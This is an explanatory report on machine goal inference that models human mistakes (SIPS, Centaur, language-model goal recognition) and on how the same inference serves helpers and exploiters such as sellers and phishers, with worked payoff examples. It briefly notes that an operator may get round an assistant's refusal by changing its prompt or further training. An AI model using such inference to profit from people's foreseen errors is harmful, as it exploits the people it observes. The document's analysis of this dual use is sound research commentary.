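# Dual use of models that infer human plans from mistakes

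## How a machine infers a goal from a mistaken action

Goal inference, or plan recognition, means working out from someone's actions what they are trying to achieve and by what steps. People do this from an early age. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed in 2006 that 18-month-old infants will help an adult whom they have just watched try something and fail. Many computer programs for the same task assume that the person acts more or less sensibly. Some add an error model, which describes how, and how often, a person's actions depart from what would serve their goal, so that even a failed or foolish action counts as evidence of the goal behind it. This is error-aware goal inference. An assistant can use it to step in before a plan fails, while an opponent, a fraudster, a seller or a police force can use it to foresee the same failure and take advantage of it. In this report, the target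 is the person whose goals and mistakes the program models, and the operator is whoever runs the program and decides what to do with its output.

A person is in a maze with two gems. The red gem is behind two locked doors, one after the other, and the yellow gem is in the open. Each key can open only one door. The person has one key, and instead of collecting more from elsewhere in the maze, they walk to the first door and unlock it. They now have no key for the second door, and the other keys are out of reach. Which gem did they want?

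Human observers tend to answer that the person wanted the red gem, even though it is now the only one the person cannot get. A program that treats people as nearly rational tends to infer that the person wanted the yellow one.

### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational person

Both answers can come from the same rule. Bayes' rule for goals is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of each goal before the program observes any actions. The second is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act in this way. The program multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions. The rule is uncontroversial, but the likelihood is disputed because specifying it requires a theory of human behaviour.

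The usual theory is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model. It describes a person who knows the best plan but sometimes picks a worse action at random. The worse the action, the less likely they are to pick it. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × [R + V]), where R is the immediate reward of the action and V is the reward the person can expect from the resulting position onwards. A large α means the person almost always takes the best action, and as α approaches zero their choices become almost random. A program can give every step a reward of −1 so that shorter routes to the goal score higher.

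The problem comes from how the program computes V. It works out the best course from every position in the maze, and the model then assumes the person knows all of this. The model therefore allows for slips but not for a failure to think ahead. Spending the only key on the first door puts the red gem permanently out of reach, so for somebody who wants red it is about the worst move available, and the model rates it as very unlikely. For somebody who wants yellow, the same move only wastes a few steps. When a person who wants red makes this mistake, the program therefore counts it as evidence that they don't want red.

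Backtracking causes a related error. Suppose a person sets off for one gem, discovers that they need another key, and turns back. The noisily rational model treats each move as a separate random draw, so undoing an earlier move counts as fairly ordinary, and the program is slow to revise its estimate of the goal. The program must also solve the whole maze for every possible goal before it can interpret a single step, which is infeasible in large problems.

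### A person who plans a little way ahead

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, moved the randomness from acting to planning. They model a person as a boundedly rational planner who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again.

The modelled person begins with a budget, which is the largest number of positions they will examine before they stop. The program draws this budget at random from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters. The first sets how readily the person carries on after each position, and the second sets how many times they must feel like giving up before they do. With the values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in most of their tests (0.95 and 2), the average budget is 38 positions, and very short and very long searches are both rare.

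The program then searches using a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each position s, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough guess of the remaining distance to the goal, h(s). Ordinary A* always explores the position with the lowest total, f(s). The noisy version picks a position with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it usually explores promising positions first, and a larger γ makes the search more random. The rough guess strongly affects which positions the program explores. In the maze, it measures distance and ignores the doors, so a position just past the first door looks excellent to a person who wants the red gem, because it is close to the gem.

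When the budget runs out, the search stops, and the person has a partial plan leading to the last position they chose to explore. They follow it without further thought and plan again, with a fresh budget, only when the plan ends or something happens that they did not plan for. A person like this can easily use up a key to get nearer to a gem and notice the second door only afterwards. In the model, this mistake comes from ending the search too soon, not from clumsiness or indifference to the gem.

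### Working backwards from the moves

That procedure generates behaviour from a goal, whereas the observer must infer the goal from behaviour. An exact answer would require summing over every plan the person might have had in mind at every moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, known as particles. Each particle contains a goal, a partial plan for reaching it, and the position the person should have reached by now if they were following that plan. The algorithm draws the first goals from the prior, so with equal priors about half of the particles in the two-gem maze would have the red gem as their goal and half the yellow. Each time the person moves, SIPS advances every particle one step, running the noisy planner to extend any plan that doesn't already cover that step. It then multiplies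 each particle's weight by the probability of the observed position given the position the particle predicted, so particles that predicted a different position lose weight. The estimated probability that the person wants the red gem is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, as tends to happen after a while, SIPS copies the heavy particles, discards the light ones, and tries to revise those that remain. One kind of revision proposes a new goal close to where the person is now standing, which can bring back a goal that the algorithm dropped too early. Another goes back to roughly the moment when the particle's story diverged from the person's real path, and replans from there. SIPS uses a standard statistical test (Metropolis-Hastings) to choose which revisions to keep.

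Because the modelled person plans only as they go along, the observer can do the same, which saves a lot of computation. In the gem maze, SIPS needed 3.3 seconds of preparation, while a noisily rational baseline needed 3,326. In a computer security task with 20 possible goals and around 10^30 possible states, the baseline spent five hours preparing and then did no better than chance.

### The key and the gem, with numbers

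The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the two gems have equal priors, and a noisily rational model assigns "unlock the first door" a probability of 0.05 if the person wants red and 0.10 if they want yellow. The posterior for red is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 0.33, so the program infers that yellow is the more likely goal.

Now suppose the person is short-sighted with probability 0.6, and a short-sighted person who wants red unlocks the door with probability 0.9. Everything else is unchanged. The likelihood for red becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, and the posterior for red rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.10), or about 0.85.

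| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of unlocking | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants red, short-sighted | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Wants red, plans ahead | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Wants yellow | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the most important one, the program assigns a probability of 0.82 to the explanation that the person wants the red gem and has failed to think about the second door. It infers the goal and the mistake together from one action, and it could not have inferred the goal nearly as well without the mistake. Operators need this information whether or not they want to help the person, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that governments, militaries and the security industry were likely to co-opt mature versions of the technology.

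With these numbers, the red gem becomes a more likely goal than the yellow one once the chance that the person is short-sighted passes about 6%. But the inference depends heavily on the error model. A program built to assume frequent blunders can reconcile almost any action with almost any goal, and if this person unlocked the door out of curiosity on the way to the yellow gem, the program assigns a high probability to the wrong goal.

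### Mistaken goals, mistaken plans, mistaken actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the planner to cover two kinds of mistake besides short-sighted planning.

A person with a mistaken goal temporarily pursues something that resembles what they want. Somebody stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" may build "paer" because they have the spelling wrong. The model represents this as a small chance at each step that the goal turns into a scrambled version of itself, or back again. A person with a mistaken plan has the right goal but has not thought far enough ahead, as with the key and the two doors, which the model represents through the limited search. In a mistaken action, the goal and plan are both sound, but the person accidentally does something else, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The model represents this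 as a small chance of doing something other than the planned action.

One observation can fit several of these explanations. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. It looks like a slip if they turn back after one step, but like a failure to plan if they get as far as the bus stop. The difference matters for predicting what they will do next, because a slip is soon over, whereas a person with a bad plan will keep following it.

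### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

In the first small test of SIPS against human judgement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed eight people ten paths through gem mazes, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked every six steps which gem the character was after. The answers from SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human answers. The correlation for a noisily rational model was 0.51, even though the researchers had given it the full set of paths in advance to help with its calculations. On one path with backtracking, the noisily rational model still favoured the yellow gem after the character had turned round, while people and SIPS switched.

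Alanqary and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. For the gem task, they recruited 20 people online, paid them according to how much probability they placed on the true goal, and analysed the answers of 18. Over 16 paths, the full model's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.87. In the two-door case, which was one of these paths, both people and the full model gave the red gem a higher probability after the character unlocked the first door, while the noisily rational model shifted probability from red to yellow. In the block task, with 32 people recruited and 27 analysed, the full model's correlation was 0.86. People recognised "paer" as a botched "pear", but the noisily rational model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

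Simpler models with only action noise did slightly better than the full model on paths in the gem task where the only errors were slips. The noisily rational model also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, probably because the characters corrected them after a move or two, which made them look like slips. A richer error model is useful when a mistake lasts, and most useful when nobody can undo it.

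All of these correlations measure whether a program agrees with human observers about the goals of a computer-generated character, on paths that the researchers designed to contain particular mistakes. They do not measure whether real people make those mistakes, or whether the observers would be right about real people. The 2020 work has a little evidence on this. Five people produced 30 paths each in two of the tasks, and three quarters of the way through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a block task. These results are encouraging, but they come from only five people and a handful of possible goals.

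Later data at least confirm that failing and replanning are a normal part of pursuing a goal. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses 144 recordings of people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The recordings contain 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal or subgoal, about seven per recording, and the players recovered from 916 of them. A program that took every failed attempt as a sign that the player wanted something else would usually be wrong.

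### Centaur: predicting choices from data

SIPS relies on a few assumptions about human error that its designers wrote by hand. The alternative is to learn the errors from records of human behaviour. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. They trained the model only to predict those choices.

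Centaur estimates the likelihood term in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of an action given a goal. In a psychology experiment, the instructions state the goal and the model predicts the participant's action, including mistakes. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants excluded from its training data and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the person's actual choice. The geometric mean of that probability was about 0.64 for Centaur, 0.57 for the specialised models psychologists had built for each experiment, and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option gambling task. In a test with economic games, it predicted human players' moves 64%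 of the time but those of an artificial player with matched statistics only 35% of the time, so it seems to have learned something specific to people. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2025) that it was "pretty impressive".

Other psychologists were much less impressed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. Both may well be right, but an operator who wants to know what a target will do next doesn't need a theory of the mind. Objections about where the predictions fail are more relevant here. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory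 and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice from everything they have done so far and producing a whole sequence of human-like choices unaided. A model that repeats the last choice can predict quite well, because people often repeat themselves, but it will fail completely at producing a human-like sequence. In a gambling task where the better option switches halfway through, Centaur was good at predicting individual choices, although these came from a standard learning model rather than from people. When it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported more favourable results for unaided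 play, including on one of the same tasks, where Centaur's total winnings matched those of human players. Namazova and colleagues instead examined how the quality of its choices changed during the game, and found that this did not resemble human play.

An operator can therefore rely on Centaur more for predicting a target's next move than for predicting the next twenty. An operator who can watch the target and update after every step needs to predict only the next move. Simulated participants may still be useful. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of people to develop theories of choice, and found that these theories can generalise to human data.

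Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. A model that followed the instructions would have pressed J. Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices, somewhat less well than before but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It still beat them on two tasks when given only the list of past choices. Inferring a goal with Bayes' rule requires a likelihood that changes with the goal. If Centaur's predictions depend so little on what the instructions ask for, writing a different goal into the prompt may not give a reliable estimate of how a person with that goal would behave.

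*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) has since answered part of this criticism with a broader test. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text across 27 experiments. When they blanked out what the participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and fell below chance. So these models use the content of the task, not just the sequence of button presses. Size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur, and training took between 3 and 49 hours on a single processor. On unfamiliar experiments the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model with no training on human choices. Almost anyone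 can therefore build an inexpensive predictor of human error for situations that resemble ones psychologists have already studied.

### What ordinary language models expect of people

Most operators will use a general-purpose language model rather than train a Centaur, and there is evidence that such models expect people to be more rational than they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* when they compared GPT-4o and several of its contemporaries with a large dataset of human decisions. However, when models and people were asked to infer things about others from their choices, the two agreed closely. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect each other to behave, which is more rationally than they do. This is also a reason for caution about the experiments of 2020 and 2021,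 which used the judgement of human observers as the standard. A somewhat later group of models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also overestimated people's rationality in a number-guessing game, as The Daily Star reported in *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

Part of the cause may be the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a successor to Psych-101 with data from 208,021 people and found that raw models predicted human responses better than the finished assistants in almost every comparison. The effect is small (around a tenth of a standard deviation) but has grown with newer generations of the Qwen models. Further training need not have this effect, since Centaur's training improved predictions on new tasks. Giving the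 models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores made practically no difference to how well they predicted that individual. The models already had the person's earlier choices from the same session, so the result suggests that a profile adds little to a record of behaviour, not that individuals are unpredictable.

### Language models that infer goals

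Programs that use language models to do the goal inference itself have multiplied in 2026. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions that an agent had taken. They compared the models with a conventional method that counts how many of the steps required for each goal the agent has already completed. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, included the true goal among its top choices in 67% of problems when it saw a tenth of the actions, and in 97% when it saw them all. The conventional method rose from 45% to 99%. GPT-OSS's early lead is partly an artefact, because with little evidence it named about five goals at a time, while the conventional method named one or two. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, rose from 47% to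 79%. GPT-4o stayed at about 44% however many actions it saw, apparently because it relied on which goals seemed plausible at the outset.

None of this work accounts for mistakes, because Gusmão and colleagues assumed that every observed action was accurate and belonged to a plan that reached the goal. Their results show that some language models can accumulate evidence about a competent agent, but not how those models would interpret the actions of the person with the wasted key.

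Several groups combine the two approaches. The Bayesian approach keeps goals and beliefs as explicit quantities that a researcher can inspect and alter, but somebody has to specify the environment and the likelihood by hand, and accuracy can suffer when real behaviour breaks the assumptions, as *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out. A language model can supply some of these parts. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), it predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, and the robot compares those predictions with what the person did instead of calculating a likelihood. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), language models propose the alternatives that a person might have considered, and a symbolic model weighs them. CLIPS, which *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026)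 describes, builds on the sequential approach of SIPS and uses a language model to estimate how well an ambiguous spoken or written instruction fits each possible plan. These hybrids remove much of the manual work, but they also inherit the language model's assumptions about human rationality, so a model that assumes people think ahead could bring back the earlier misreading of the wasted key.

The closest recent test of that misreading is *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026). It uses 500 generated planning problems in which a simulated user has false beliefs about the situation and therefore makes a plan that would fail. A language model is given the plan, the user's beliefs, the true situation and some of the user's goals, and must name the remaining goals. Qwen3.5-27B, the better of the two models that completed most of the problems, recovered 75% of the hidden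 goals in its best domain, a planetary rover task. It identified the complete set of goals in 52% of the rover problems and 12% of the satellite problems. Asking questions of the user, played by another language model, substantially improved results in some domains. But none of the models asked any unless instructed to, even though the user's plan could not succeed.

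## Why the same inference serves helping and exploiting

A helper who realises that someone wants the red gem and has overlooked the second door can warn them. A key seller who realises the same thing can keep quiet until the person is stuck. Ward (2025) makes the general point in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that AI systems with more theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others, may cooperate better with people but may also deceive and manipulate them.

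The argument that error-aware goal inference is dual-use has four premises:

- The posterior over goals and errors does not depend on what the operator wants to do with it.
- Anyone who has the observations can compute it.
- Changing the objective that uses it is cheap.
- Knowing about the error raises the gain that an exploiter can expect.

If all of these are true, anyone who builds a program that detects when people are about to fail has also built much of what is needed to profit from those failures.

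### A helper and a seller in the maze

The payoffs in this example are hypothetical, like the probabilities in the gem maze. An observer sees the person fit their only key into the first door but not yet turn it. Suppose this is as informative as seeing them unlock the door. The error-aware program then assigns a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82, to the explanation that they want the red gem and have not thought about the second door.

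A helper can interrupt to warn the person. If the program is right, the person gains 10 by collecting another key first. If it is wrong, they lose 6 by making a pointless detour. A seller can instead stay silent, wait for the person to get stuck, and offer them the missing key. The seller gains 8 if the program is right, and loses 5 if it is wrong and nobody wants the key.

The helper's expected value is (9/11 × 10) − (2/11 × 6), or about 7.1. The seller's is (9/11 × 8) − (2/11 × 5), or about 5.6. Both values are positive, so both the helper and the seller act.

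| | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected value, error-aware (0.82) | Expected value, error-blind (0.33) | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 10 | 6 | 7.1 | −0.67 | 0.375 |
| Seller | 8 | 5 | 5.6 | −0.67 | 0.385 |

The noisily rational program has no category for short-sighted people, so its figure of 0.33 is the probability that the person wants red at all. Even if everybody who wanted red needed the warning, the helper and the seller would each expect to lose 0.67 by acting. Neither acts, so the person loses the gem and the seller loses a sale.

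With these payoffs, almost any evidence strong enough for the helper to act on is also strong enough for the seller. Other payoffs would separate the two cases. For example, if the person lost only 1 from a false alarm, the helper should speak up at any probability above 9%. The seller is harder to deter once the inference is accurate, because they would have to lose more than 36 on each mistaken attempt before the plan became unprofitable.

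The seller also has more time than a helper, who has to reach the right conclusion before the person turns the key. The seller can wait until the person is standing at the second door without a key.

### Whether the operator's aim affects the inference

Neither the prior nor the likelihood in Bayes' rule refers to the operator's purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, used SIPS to infer the goals of characters in a maze and of an attacker on a computer network who might be planning vandalism or data theft on up to ten servers. Halfway through an attack, SIPS ranked the attacker's true goal first 87% of the time. Someone running SIPS on a network would normally be trying to stop the attacker, but an assistant would use the same algorithm to help its user.

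One objection is that the operator's purpose affects the inputs to the inference. Somebody has to decide which goals are possible, how likely each one is beforehand, and which mistakes to allow for. A seller might list only things a person could buy, while a helper might include goals that make nobody any money. People also behave differently depending on who they think is watching. A shopper who suspects that showing interest will raise the price may pretend not to care, so the probability of an action given a goal also depends on the operator.

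These points limit the premise but don't refute it. An account of what someone wants and what they have overlooked is useful for both helping and exploiting them, even if a helper and an exploiter would each have written it a little differently. Researchers could test this by giving two teams the same recordings, asking one to help the people in them and the other to make money from them, and then swapping the teams' inference programs. If each team did almost as well with the other's program, the premise would hold.

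### Who can make the inference

The software is fairly easy to obtain or build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published their code, and small models that predict human choices, like those of Oh and Gobet, take little compute to train.

An operator does not need an exact account of how the target plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on simulated characters who planned differently from the way it assumed. In the gem maze, which had three possible goals, SIPS ranked the true goal first 73% of the time three quarters of the way through a path when its assumptions were correct. This fell to 53% for characters who gave up planning much sooner and rose to 90% for characters with a better sense of distance. But in a block-stacking task, accuracy dropped from 87% to 43% when the characters used a much cruder measure of their progress.

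The observations are much harder to get. SIPS had a complete description of the maze, a short list of possible goals and a view of every move. Outsiders rarely know as much about someone's finances or health, and a shopkeeper can see what a customer buys but not what the customer is trying to do with it. So "anyone who has the observations" may be a small group, which would make the premise much less alarming. A good test would restrict the program to what a particular outsider can see, such as one shop's sales records, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

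### Changing the objective

In the maze, turning the helper into the seller means replacing one pair of payoffs with another. SIPS makes this easy because it only produces probabilities, and an operator can attach any decision rule to them.

But the decision rule is a small part of a working system. The seller has to own keys, reach the person at the right moment and collect the money, and the inference provides none of this. The change may also be harder when a single language model both interprets people and replies to them, because there is no separate table of payoffs to edit and the model's training may lead it to refuse. An operator may be able to get round the refusal with the extra work of changing the prompt or training the model further.

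In their paper's broader impact statement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised concerns about abuse for "manipulative, offensive, or surveillance purposes", but wrote that their system was nowhere near the level of integration that active surveillance or manipulation would need. That was a fair description of a program for gem mazes and lettered blocks in 2020. Researchers could measure the remaining work by recording the labour and computing needed to convert a particular assistant into a competent exploiter, and comparing this with what it takes to build the exploiter from scratch.

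### What the error is worth to an exploiter

In the maze, the seller does nothing without the error model and has an expected gain of 5.6 with it. More generally, accurate information cannot reduce the expected gain of someone who uses it sensibly, since they can always ignore it.

The error model adds nothing, however, if a wrong guess costs the seller nothing instead of 5. Even the error-blind program then calculates an expected gain of 2.67, so the seller offers a key to everybody who comes through the first door, with or without the error model. Somebody who sends a million identical fraudulent emails is in roughly this position. Knowing who is about to make a mistake is most useful when each attempt is slow or risky, for instance because it takes an hour of conversation or might attract the police.

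Inaccurate information can also cost the exploiter money. If only a third of the people who put their key in the first door were short-sighted and wanted the red gem, a seller who trusted the figure of 0.82 would lose an average of 0.67 each time. Competition may also reduce the gain, because a rival could win customers by warning them. A natural test would be to have two otherwise identical exploiters deal with real people, give only one of them an error model, and compare their earnings after subtracting the cost of failed attempts.

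### Predicting people without understanding them

The helper and the seller in the maze rely on the same probability. Outside examples like this, the helper often needs to know more than the exploiter.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner loves Doritos and finishes any bag within reach, so they buy only small ones. The pantry's records show that Doritos disappear quickly, so it orders bigger bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry succeeds at selling Doritos but fails to serve its owner, because it has learned what they will eat and not what they want to eat. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call cases like this "inversion problems", because meeting the real objective requires working backwards from behaviour to a state of mind.

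Agan and colleagues (2022) audited Facebook's Feed, which ranked friends' posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. In the United States, Feed ranked Black friends' posts lower for white users and white friends' posts lower for Black users, even after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. When the auditors asked users to consider how much they would like to see particular posts, users valued the two groups' posts about equally. The ranking of suggested new friends, whom people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Feed seems to have learned from quick, automatic clicks, which predict the next click well but are a poor guide to what the user would choose on reflection.

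Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a stronger result about the limits of behavioural evidence in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, specifies what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blunders. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

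p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows a person's policy π exactly and can therefore predict everything the person will do. No real observer will have evidence this good, yet Armstrong and Mindermann show that it rules out no reward function, so the person's behaviour fits any set of wants. For every reward function R and policy π, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π, because p can ignore R and always produce π.

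A planner like that is obviously silly, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then consider three silly explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to behave in this way.
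- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always chooses the worst action available.

Writing down any of these silly explanations takes a description of the person's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Applying a correct explanation's planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, so the explanation must contain at least as much information as the behaviour does. No correct explanation can therefore be much shorter than the silly ones, which makes them among the simplest.

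A realistic explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the person's biases and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this part of the result informally and present it as a conjecture. If it is right, Occam's razor favours the silly explanations over the realistic one.

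Even the realistic explanation has an almost equally simple alternative, in which everything the person wants is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The maze has a similar ambiguity. Someone who wants the red gem but plans badly will use their only key on the first door, and so will someone who plans well but wants to put the red gem permanently out of their own reach.

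Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that a helper who knows nothing about the person's planner cannot protect against a very bad outcome. Whatever the helper does, the loss is at least half of the greatest possible loss under some possible reward function.

The exploiter does not have this problem, because all of these explanations predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an informal companion to the paper, compares them to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory, and an operator who only wants to know whether the target will buy can use any of the explanations. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can require a helper to do opposite things.

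The theorem applies to observers who start with no assumptions about people, but real observers always have some. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share normative assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Nobody could derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. SIPS also makes such assumptions through its list of plausible goals and its short-sighted planner. The probability of 0.82 in the maze depends on assumptions like these as much as on the key in the door.

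A person's reasoning can also help reveal their goals. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money, and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the only cards that beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Someone who could follow her reasoning and understood what its steps meant would know which of these opposite goals she had.

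A helper can also talk to the person. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) note that people make serious mistakes and also want different things. Leaving people alone doesn't correct their mistakes, and nudging everyone in one direction largely ignores their differences. They suggest that AI could act as a thought partner that helps each person work out what they would want on reflection. This might reveal some of what the person wants that their behaviour doesn't show, but it requires their time and cooperation, which an exploiter often doesn't need.

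### The lottery buyer

A woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Perhaps she enjoys spending the weekend imagining what she would do with the money, and thinks that is well worth two dollars. Or perhaps she greatly overestimates her chance of winning. The lottery's sales forecast is the same in both cases. A friend who wants to help her needs to know which is true, because explaining the odds could save her money if she overestimates them, but would only spoil her fun if she buys the ticket to daydream.

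In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023) studied this question in the United States, where people spent $87 billion on lottery tickets in 2019, or $679 per household. They first looked at sales of the two large multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball, and found that adding a dollar to the expected value of the jackpot raised sales more than three times as much as taking a dollar off the price. Buyers therefore behave as if a tiny chance of an enormous prize were much larger than it is. They could be making a mistake, enjoying dreaming about jackpots, or both, but we can't tell which from the sales figures.

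A lottery can sell more tickets without settling that question. Over the 2010s, both games made their jackpots harder to win, so that the prize money built up for longer. The average jackpot rose from $37 million to $103 million, while the expected winnings per dollar spent fell.

To separate mistakes from enjoyment, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample about self-control, financial knowledge, statistical reasoning, beliefs about lottery returns and how much people enjoyed playing. From the answers, they predicted that Americans would spend 43% less on lotteries if they had perfect self-control, correct beliefs about returns, and the financial and statistical skills of the highest scorers in the sample. They caution that this prediction is based on correlations and doesn't measure the causal effect of the biases. It also depends on treating the highest scorers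 as the standard for an unbiased buyer, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Lockwood and colleagues' results also show how a helper could go wrong. Lotteries pay out about 60% of what they take in as prizes, but the average person in the survey thought it was 29%. Correcting that one mistake to protect lottery players might well persuade them to buy more tickets. It is also unclear whether buyers as a group need protecting. The model the researchers fitted to their data suggests that the current games increase welfare overall but may harm the heaviest spenders.

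### Exploitation that needs the goal

A record of someone's past behaviour is not always enough to exploit them. A fraudster who writes to one particular person has to invent a message that the person has never seen, and it is much more likely to work if it fits something they are already trying to do. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) describes a phishing attack in which the attacker's only action is to send an email. The recipient, busy with routine tasks, follows the link and types in the password. To design such an email for one person, the attacker needs to know what that person's tasks are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that inferring what someone wants is often more useful than copying their behaviour when the situation is new.

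This is a good objection to the simple claim that exploiters need to model only a person's behaviour while helpers need to model the person's mind, because a tailored lure can require much the same knowledge as a tailored warning. But a fraudster needs to understand the target's goal only well enough to predict the target's response. An error about the goal that doesn't change this prediction makes no difference to the fraudster, whereas a helper who makes the same error may do harm.

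The fraudster also finds out quickly about the mistakes that do matter, because the target doesn't click. A helper may never find out, because someone who takes bad advice can look exactly like someone who takes good advice.

### Evidence that a program can step in before a failure

Sometimes the helper already knows the goal and only has to decide when to interrupt. Weerawardhana and colleagues studied this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to clear a path for one car. They told 136 university students that each puzzle contained a forbidden vehicle and could be solved without moving it, but did not say which vehicle it was. Sixty-six students moved it, most of them more than once.

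Weerawardhana and colleagues then trained several classifiers on 70% of the games and tested them on the rest. The classifiers predicted from the moves so far whether a player was about to move the forbidden vehicle, using simple facts such as how often the player had undone the previous move and how much space had opened up around that vehicle. One move ahead, the best classifier caught 95% of the cases, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It did equally well three moves ahead, when a player would still have time to change course. The researchers compared the classifiers with a standard plan-recognition program that treated finishing the puzzle and moving the forbidden vehicle as the player's two possible goals. One move ahead, that program caught 56% of the cases, and 67% of its alarms were correct.

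The standard program did badly because people rarely aim for the outcome that a helper wants to prevent. Weerawardhana and colleagues illustrate this with someone crossing a grid with a hidden pit. Two of three equally short routes to the destination go through the pit. The program compares how well the person's steps so far fit two goals, "reach the destination" and "reach the pit". On a route through the pit, the steps fit both goals equally well until the person falls in.

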